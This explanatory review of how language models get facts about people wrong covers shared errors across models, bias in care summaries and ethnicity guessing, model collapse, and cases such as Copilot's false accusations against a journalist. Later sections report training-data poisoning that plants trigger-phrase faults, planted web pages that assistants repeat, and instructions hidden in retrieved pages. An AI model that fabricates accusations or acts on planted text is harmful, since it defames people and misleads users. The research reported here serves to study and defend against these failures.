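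The result depends on what the search finds, and for Tomas it may find nothing. Blocking every unsupported claim would then have the same drawback as the Licensing Oracle, while allowing such claims would leave the invented conviction in place. A false source is worse, because the checker will confirm the accusation in the misprinted article. It may also mistake an accurate report about another man called Tomas V. for evidence against him. No single accuracy figure is meaningful for this method, since a checker that works well on Wikipedia topics may be nearly useless for a private individual.

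A correct source in the prompt does not guarantee a correct answer either, because the model may ignore it. Hu and colleagues describe LUMINA, a 2026 method that measures how much an answer draws on the retrieved text and how much on the model's own parameters. This could help detect when an assistant has embellished an accurate article, but not when it has faithfully summarised an inaccurate one.

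### False answers with high certainty

Detectors based on uncertainty rely on a model being less certain when it is wrong. *HACK* tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave the right one in all six attempts. The questions each model knew were then repeated in new prompts, some of which told the model to be accurate, and the models got 3–14% of them wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The new prompts also contained fewer worked examples, so the instruction alone may not have caused the change.

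Some methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but failed disproportionately on errors the model made with high certainty. A probe trained specifically on such cases did better, but only by 1–5%.

Steering helped establish whether the model had the knowledge. Steering adds no information, so it should mainly correct errors about things the model knows. It corrected 13–21% of errors on trivia questions that the model had earlier answered correctly, and 5–7% on those it had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the two kinds of error are distinct, but most errors of both kinds remained.

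### Does the model know that it does not know?

Some evidence suggests that models have information about what they can't recall. They contain features that distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they can't, and these features affect whether the model declines to answer. Other internal signals predict errors better than chance before the answer appears. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked it about its internal state. The model sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly.

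However, these signals do not always match what the model knows. The Karpathy example shows that a feature for a familiar name can be active when the model lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues therefore leave open whether Claude has any deeper awareness of its knowledge or only guesses from the name what it is likely to know. "Don't know" features can also respond to something other than ignorance. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that an "I don't know" feature was more active when a model played the role of a child, although the model could normally answer the question.

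*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. If so, a detector might notice that a model has nothing to recall about Tomas but miss a false claim that the model learned from a newspaper. Ruddell (2026), in *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window*, found no warning signal in 72 test conditions and concludes that a hallucinating model does not know that it does not know. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on one measure of how activations change, and probes do find signals in other models.

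The evidence suggests that models often carry usable information about whether they can recall something, but do not reliably act on it or report it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its activations distinguished them from known ones. Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor test of its claims about another person, and the same caution applies when a model audits its own claims about a user.

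## Why do some errors repeat across people, answers and models?

Asking a question again, or asking a different assistant, does not expose an error that repeats. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, often because it learned a strong association from its training text. It may make the same mistake about many members of a group, partly because the training text covers groups unevenly. Models from different companies also share mistakes, probably because the companies use similar data and methods.

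### The same wrong answer every time

A model repeats an answer when it gives that answer a much higher probability than any alternative. Suppose a model has a 95% probability of answering that Tomas V., the fictional clerk, committed fraud, and a 5% probability of answering that he committed burglary. If somebody asks ten times, there is about a 60% chance that the model will answer fraud every time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of that answer to 99.7% and the chance of getting it ten times in a row to about 97%, although the accusation is no better supported.

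Crime reports about people with similar names can be enough to create the association, even without any text about Tomas. Models can similarly associate an illness with one gender. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o by having each write 15,000 fictional patient cases covering 15 cardiovascular conditions. Compared with US figures on who has these conditions, GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15, by 30% on average. Any one fictional man with heart disease is plausible, so the error shows only in the totals.

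The format of a question can also produce repeated errors. On multiple-choice tests, models tend to favour certain answer positions, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). A model may therefore repeat a wrong choice because of its position in the list rather than a false association about the subject.

### Women's needs in care summaries

Some English councils use language models to summarise social workers' long case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries depend on the person's gender. The notes came from a London local authority and described the needs of 617 older people. Llama 3 rewrote each note for the opposite gender, turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith" and changing nothing else. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentence or word counts no longer matched, and notes that would not make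 sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024. Both versions of a note describe the same needs, so a consistent difference between the summaries must come from the model.

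Gemma showed the largest differences:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Male versions | Female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

Summaries about men contained only about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than those about women, but some individual pairs differed greatly. In one pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man living alone had a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman with the same notes was independent "despite her limitations". The word "text" appeared more often in summaries about women because Gemma often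 began them by describing the document instead of the person.

Gemma mostly left information out and rarely invented any. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms, almost 1.6 million checks, and found only 18 terms that a model had added without support. The summaries therefore contain a systematic error but few hallucinations. A program that checks each sentence against the notes would probably pass the summaries, because phrases such as "health complications" are true.

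Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any of the measures, so this fault is not inevitable. BART and T5 showed some. In one pair of summaries, BART added that the woman makes unwise decisions about her care, but left this out of the man's summary. A model that shows no significant differences in one task may still show bias in another. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

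Councils allocate care by need, so Rickman warns that women could receive less care if staff rely on such summaries. This is plausible, but the study did not follow any care decisions. It also used small models and notes of at most 500 words from one area. Gender differences are common in related research. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviewed 16 studies that tested for gender bias, and 15 found it, though studies that find nothing may be less likely to be published. Tools that transcribe social workers' conversations can also insert things nobody said.

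### Guessing ethnicity from a name

An average accuracy figure can hide a group for which a model is nearly always wrong. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models people's names and locations, asked for their race, religious sect or caste, and checked the answers against official records. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for up to 84.7% of voters in a sample of 300 from Florida, and for 83.8% in the main Florida sample of 10,000, which had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. A standard statistical method that combines surnames with local population figures reached 68.2%. Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 64.3% of 3,500 Lebanese voters, 500 from each of seven sects.

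The errors fell very unevenly:

| Sample | Group | Share that Gemini misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Hispanic | 7.7% |
| Florida | White | 11.6% |
| Florida | Black | 18.3% |
| Florida | Asian | 27.2% |
| Lebanon | Armenian Orthodox | 2.6% |
| Lebanon | Shia | 13.6% |
| Lebanon | Maronite | 23.0% |
| Lebanon | Sunni | 23.2% |
| Lebanon | Druze | 44.8% |
| Lebanon | Roman Orthodox | 54.8% |
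| Lebanon | Roman Catholic | 87.8% |

In Florida, Black and Asian voters made up half the sample but about 70% of the 1,620 people Gemini misclassified. In Lebanon, three of the seven sects accounted for 75% of the errors.

Such gaps could arise because two groups use the same names, or because the model has seen too few names from one group. Shared names seem to explain the Roman Catholic result, since none of the six models got more than 12.2% of these voters right and many of their names probably overlap with those of other Christian sects. India provides an example of the second cause. Gemini correctly identified all 47 members of parliament from constituencies reserved for Scheduled Tribes, so their names do indicate their group, but GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, identified only 14.

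More training data would help with gaps in coverage, but it cannot separate two groups whose members have the same names. In such cases, a model tends to choose the larger group. A later and broader paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, October 2026), confirms this tendency in several countries. In one US test with equal numbers of people from four racial groups, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of them as White when set to reason at length. It was right 33% of the time in that setting and 73% with reasoning switched off. The best result for Lebanon rose only slightly, to 66.5%.

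Even in a group with good results, the errors aren't random. Dasanaike points out that they may disadvantage people whose names are unusual for their group, such as multiracial or culturally assimilated people. An organisation that infers ethnicity from names will probably misclassify a woman with such a name each time it processes her file. Asking several models offers her limited protection. In Florida, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus were right about 75.2% of voters on average, but pairs of these models agreed on 86.4% on average. Two models can't both be right more often than either one is right, so each pair must have given the same wrong answer for at least 11.2% of voters on average.

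### The same mistakes in different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared mistakes, compared multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

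Models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for these shared features. One possible reason is that strong models have learned most of what can be learned from the available text, so their remaining errors are concentrated where that text is sparse or misleading. The study did not examine the training data, so it cannot confirm this. One pair of models in the study, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although no public information links the two.

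A third is too low a benchmark, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and models favour certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* therefore compared how often GPT-4.1 and three Claude models shared errors with how often they would do so by chance, given each model's answering habits. Their confident errors still appeared to be partly shared, but the test had only 46 questions and not every comparison was statistically significant. All four models were wrong on six of the questions. Shared training data could explain this, but so could mistakes in the questions.

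Forecasting gives some evidence that the difficulty of questions only partly explains why models share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters also face hard questions, but their errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is approximate.

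#### Why a vote may not help

A majority vote removes fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models were unanimously wrong on 172 of 3,000 questions about the features of the world's writing systems.

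Adding more models doesn't eliminate shared errors, because a vote can't pick the right answer if none of the models gives it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The expected share, based on the correlations between pairs of models, was only 2.3%.

These results apply more directly to judgements than to invented biographies. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, and Tan and colleagues found that a second model rarely repeated an error that the first made consistently. Two models may both invent a conviction for Tomas but name different offences. When they decide whether to accept or reject his application, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong give the same answer.

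### Three offices and one fault

Suppose three offices each assess the same 10,000 eligible people, and each wrongly rejects 2% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million, so the expected number of people rejected by all three is 0.08. If the offices use the same model and it has one fault that affects 2% of people, all three reject the same 200 people.

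| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| People whom exactly one office rejects | 576 | 0 |
| People whom exactly two offices reject | 12 | 0 |
| People whom all three offices reject | 0.08 | 200 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 600 | 600 |

Each office's error rate is the same in both cases, as is the total of 600 wrong rejections. Fewer people suffer an error when the fault is shared, but those who do have no other office to turn to. An audit that measures each office's accuracy separately would not detect the difference.

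Real models fall between these extremes. For two offices with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of people for whom both are wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two offices' errors. With error rates of 2%, both offices wrongly reject 4 of the 10,000 people if ρ is 0, and 200 if ρ is 1. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These values would give about 75 and 55 people, though the tests used true and false claims, not applications. Using a different company's model would therefore help somewhat, but the number would still be far above 4. In the tests, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only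 slightly lower for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (9.8%).

#### Tests on hiring

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this situation with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty models rated 60 résumés, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models, about 20% got none, even when the firms used different models. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

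The same researchers also simulated a market in which each firm had one job and each applicant could accept one offer. When all the firms used a single model, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they preferred, because those the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose between them.

Real hiring data show a similar pattern, although the software was not generative AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, to assess applicants through online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. It would have recommended every applicant for at least one position if they had applied for all of them. But in an earlier experiment with 108 large firms, rejections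 closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics data do not show how many of the recommended rejections were mistakes.

### The case for a shared fault

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger of a single shared algorithm is smaller than it seems. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or many, though the algorithms affect which ten. Someone the first firm passes over can also move up the next firm's list once the first has hired its favourite.

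This is a good argument about jobs, but it doesn't apply to the three offices. A benefits office does not have to leave a fixed number of people without support, and a fraud check does not have to accuse a fixed number. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, a candidate is more likely to find a job when the firms use different algorithms. In that case, the 200 people are worse off.

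Their stronger point is that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and remove, because its rankings lead directly to the outcomes. Independent errors give nearly 600 people different bad experiences that may have nothing to connect them, while a shared fault affects 200 people who probably have something in common, such as a type of name or a gap in employment. Once a test finds the fault, one correction can help all of them, at least in future decisions. Rickman's method of comparing two versions of the same file is one such test. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, and a council could use the results to choose a model like Llama 3 over one like Gemma.

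Someone has to run such a test, though, and choose the right comparison. US guidance treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics applications, the rate for Black applicants was about 90% of the rate for White applicants, above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as the guidance requires, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants.

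Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim. It would also miss the error of a model that always says that Tomas has a conviction and never that he has none.

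Whether a test finds bias can also depend on how it signals group membership. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The models often treated Black and White users differently when the cue was dialect or an explicit statement, but there was little difference on average when it was a name or earlier conversations. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. An auditor who only swaps names could therefore approve a model that gives different advice to people who write in African American English.

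## What goes wrong when data are incomplete, outdated, machine-made or planted?

Models from different companies may share errors because they learn from much of the same text. That text leaves some people out, goes out of date, and contains false claims, machine-written passages and pages published to mislead. These faults add to the errors that a model makes even after training on error-free text.

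Faulty training text changes the model's parameters, so its effects can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A faulty page affects only the answers for which an assistant retrieves it, but it can do so within hours of publication.

### Missing people and records

If the training data contain nothing about a person, the model has to guess or decline to answer. A partial record, such as a conviction listed without the successful appeal, can do more harm than no record because it gives the model something definite to repeat.

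Gaps in the data may also differ between languages, so a model's answer about an official may depend on the language of the question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media, and they found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

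Records can also be missing from the material a user supplies. Lamba and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3, an early model, wrote fluent but invented prescriptions when given incomplete clinical prompts.

Assistants with web search may still not use a page that is available online. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, collected 17,211 citations from ten such assistants. Depending on the assistant, 20 websites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations, and different assistants favoured different websites. In a test on obscure topics, even 40 posts on a self-hosted website received no citations within a week. If Tomas V., the fictional clerk, published a correction on his own site, assistants might not use it.

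### Facts that have expired

Training data have an end date, and a model's parameters contain nothing about later events. Even a change that the data include may be hard to learn. Someone who worked for one company for ten years has probably left more traces of that job than of the one they started last month, so the model may still be more likely to name the old employer.

Web search does not fully solve this problem, because search systems can also be out of date. Liu and colleagues published articles about invented topics, deleted them all after 11 days and kept asking the assistants about the topics for four more days. Citations of the deleted articles became rarer but did not stop. ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited them throughout the four days, probably because the system still had stored copies. The test ended there, so it does not show how long a deleted page can continue to affect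 answers.

Publishing a correction may not be enough either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online and received misinformation before and after it published its fact checks.

### False text copied into training

A model learns the false claims in its training text along with the true ones, and repeated copies of a false claim increase the effect. If twenty websites republish one mistaken article and the developer doesn't remove the duplicates, the training text contains the mistake twenty times and may contain only one correction.

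A model can also make a false claim more convincing. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reviews studies in which models repeated familiar falsehoods about vaccines and cancer treatments, often adding causal explanations in scientific-sounding language. If no source contains the added explanation, the answer combines a data error with a hallucination. Similarly, a model that repeats a misprinted article's claim that Tomas committed fraud could add a motive that isn't in the article.

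### Machine-generated text

Much new text online comes from language models, and developers may collect it to train later ones. A hallucination from one model can then become an error in the training data of another. Researchers have asked what happens if this cycle continues over many generations of models, even when nobody deliberately publishes anything false.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes a gradual decline called model collapse. In the basic setting, one model learns from real data and generates a new data set, the next model learns only from that data set, and so on. The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

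Rare cases vanish first because every data set is a limited sample. Imagine 10,000 short biographies, only one of which describes a lighthouse keeper. A model that has learned the proportions perfectly gives each new biography a 1 in 10,000 chance of describing one. More generally, if a case has probability q and the model generates M examples, the chance that none of them contains the case is

(1 − q)ᴹ

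For the lighthouse keeper, this chance is about 37%. Once a data set contains no lighthouse keepers, later models cannot learn the occupation from it. The table below gives the chance that an occupation has disappeared, assuming that each new set also has 10,000 biographies and every model copies the proportions perfectly.

| Biographies with this occupation in the real data | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
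|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Chance alone is enough to cause these losses. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the process continues long enough, only one case remains, and each case's probability of being the one left equals its share of the original data. Real models also lose information because the network cannot represent every pattern and training is imperfect.

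#### The experiment

To test this with a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Given each 64-token block of that text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial data set of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on this set and continued for nine generations, repeating the whole experiment five times.

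They measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The model fine-tuned on real text had a perplexity of 34 on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. When later models learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly, although these models trained for twice as many passes through the data.

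Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about churches, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, a growing share of the output was text that the original model could easily predict, but the later models also produced some sequences that the original would never have generated.

Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events are often relevant to marginalised groups, so losing them could make models less fair. Their warning follows from the mathematics, but the language experiment measured how well models predicted text, not what they generated about particular groups. It also fine-tuned a very small model rather than pretraining one from scratch.

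#### What changes when real data remain

In the basic setting, developers discard the real data after the first generation of models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that developers avoid collapse, rather than just delay it, if they keep all earlier data and add the generated data to it.

Errors can build up when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose a model estimates the average age of a population from 100 real people, and call the expected squared error of its estimate 1 unit. It then generates 100 artificial people whose ages vary around that estimate as much as real ages do. A second model that uses only the artificial people inherits the first model's error and adds a new one of the same expected size, so its expected squared error is 2 units. If each later model repeats the process, the expected squared error reaches 10 units by the tenth model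 and keeps growing.

If the second model instead uses all 200 people, the artificial ones make up only half the data. This halves the new error, so its square adds only 1/4 of a unit. The third model adds 1/9, and the total approaches a limit:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

This number appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), which considers keeping the original data arguably much more realistic than discarding them. In the example, only a tenth of the people are real by the tenth model, and that share keeps falling towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) accordingly argues that a constant share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

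*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, finding that collapse generally persists in mixtures unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero, and that bigger models suffer more when the synthetic data differ significantly from real data. However, it compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data. In the age example, the tenth model's error is about 1.55 units if it keeps all earlier data, compared with 10 if it doesn't, but it would have been 0.1 with 1,000 real people. Both sides can therefore be right, because keeping real data stops the error from growing without limit, but generated data are a poor substitute for more real data.

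More recent theory mostly concerns how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that when developers collect some new real data in every round, collapse does not occur if those data are weighted above a certain threshold, which the paper derives. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) again proves that collapse occurs when machine-made data completely replace real data, but finds that even 1% real data makes the outcome qualitatively different.

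As of 2026, training on generated data alone is proven to cause collapse, but collapse is not inevitable for models that also learn from real text. The best models' factual recall has improved considerably since late 2025, which is evidence against a general collapse. Average scores could still hide worse recall of facts about rarely mentioned people, and Shumailov and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to track generated text across the web.

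### Planted text in training data

Planted text differs from ordinary mistakes because somebody chooses its content and may publish many copies. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, simulated a data-poisoning attack on The Pile, a popular training data set. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors.

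The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% while performance on standard language benchmarks did not change. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's output with a structured collection of biomedical knowledge. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

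Adding clean training text does not necessarily weaken the effect of planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models of every size, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

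The planted fault made the models produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. In smaller experiments, planted text made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. None of these tests involved a false fact. Planting a false claim about a well-known person might take more than 250 documents, because the claim would compete with many true statements. For somebody like Tomas there may be no competing text, but a model might not memorize a few pages about him.

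### Planted pages in search results

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship that does not exist. Futurism reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Claude did not. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google says this only clarifies existing rules.

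Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg had already done something similar with an illness. In early 2024, they invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens, and described it in two blog posts and two research reports. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April Copilot was describing it as a rare condition, Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these users had not named the condition. The assistants probably found the reports through web search, since only a few months had passed, though the article does not establish this.

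The reports were obviously fake. They included thanks to a colleague on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Some scientists cited them anyway. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* describes how three researchers in India treated the reports as genuine in a paper that the journal *Cureus* later retracted. Before the retraction, an AI assistant that checked published research could have found apparent confirmation that the disease was real.

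#### How much reliable text already exists

Both inventions were about subjects that no other page discussed, namely hot-dog contests among technology journalists and a disease called bixonimania. When Liu and colleagues compared subjects with different amounts of existing coverage, eight of the ten assistants cited the team's articles about an invented concept within seven days, but only three cited the team's articles on a widely discussed opinion topic.

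| Subject of the published articles | Assistants that cited them | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Widely discussed opinion topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only answers given on or after the day an assistant first cited an article, so they overstate how often answers were affected overall. The subjects also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to existing coverage. For nine of the ten invented subjects in a further test, at least one assistant cited an article or repeated a planted detail. These techniques are already for sale. The researchers paid a marketing service $14 to publicise a fictitious research topic, and within an hour after the posts appeared, Doubao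 repeated invented details from one of them.

Political falsehoods usually attract journalists and fact-checkers, and assistants handle them better. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than both. NPR also reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce.

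The remaining quarter matters because some governments publish on an enormous scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots rather than readers. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard found that Copilot repeated a false story about a mass petition to impeach Taiwan's president, citing one of a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

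Chatbots with web access can also give false answers to questions they would otherwise have declined. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises earlier NewsGuard audits on controversial news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots began to search the web for current events, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of answers that spread false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard considers the fall in refusals a key factor in this rise. NPR's better results came from different questions and a different scoring method, so they do not show how much chatbots have improved since.

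Chatbots can also repeat a false story after it has been refuted. In March 2026, faked videos showed two rock musicians, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months after fact-checkers had exposed the videos, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. Of the 24 answers, 11 were a confident yes. One answer from Claude named another musician, Serj Tankian, as the best example, but the reporters found no such criticism by him. The videos may have made the chatbots more likely to repeat the general claim, but Tankian's part in it appears to be invented.

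Some assistants add a warning to a doubtful claim, but readers can easily miss it. When Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer did not mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

Retrieved pages can contain false statements, and they can also contain instructions that a model may follow. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes such instructions as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that search or act for a user. A planted instruction could change how an assistant evaluates a person even if every fact in that person's file is correct.

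### What cleaner data can fix

Cleaner data help most when an error has an identifiable source, such as the misprinted article about Tomas. Correcting the article should eventually stop assistants that rely on search from repeating the claim, but a model that learned it in training will also need retraining or a correction supplied with the question. Including fact-checking articles in training data may also greatly improve models' answers to questions about false stories, according to research by Wack and others reported by NPR.

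However, a study from Washington University in St. Louis, also reported by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Removing false pages would not prevent such fabrications, nor would it stop a model from merging two people with the same name or learning a prejudice from accurate crime reports.

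Errors caused by missing data are harder to fix when they concern private individuals. A developer could reduce them by collecting a person's birthday, employment history and court records, but this would expose far more of the person's life than most questions about them justify. Mistaken entries in benefit systems raise a different problem, because an official may act on them without checking them.

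## What have models falsely said about named people, and what followed?

Tomas V. is invented, but models have produced similar accusations against real people. In August 2024, output from Microsoft's assistant Bing Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a 54-year-old man who faced charges of child abuse and had confessed in court. It also described him as a con man who defrauded widows and had escaped from a psychiatric institution. The output included his phone number and home address, and called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family.

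Bernklau is a court reporter. According to Magnussen and Böhme, who know of no accusation against him, all of these crimes came from cases he had reported on. An output filter stopped Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all, without correcting the error. The filter ended Copilot's accusations, but readers and possible employers could no longer find his work through the assistant.

### Eight ways to get a person wrong

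Magnussen and Böhme looked for similar cases in three databases of AI incidents, in complaints by the privacy organisation noyb and in earlier research. They found very few, so they also drew on studies of language model errors in general. They used this material to develop a taxonomy with eight dimensions, each describing a way in which a statement about a person can be wrong.

| Dimension | What is wrong | False statement | Facts |
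|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | an invented event or detail | A former student accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment | Turley has no connection with sexual harassment |
| Role | the person's part in a real event | Brian Hood has a conviction from a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank | Hood was the whistleblower |
| Relation | the link between real people or organisations | Mark Walters was treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation | The foundation gave Walters an award |
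| Identity | whom the details belong to | Senator Grundy served in the 1830s and again from 1929 to 1930 | Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy were different senators |
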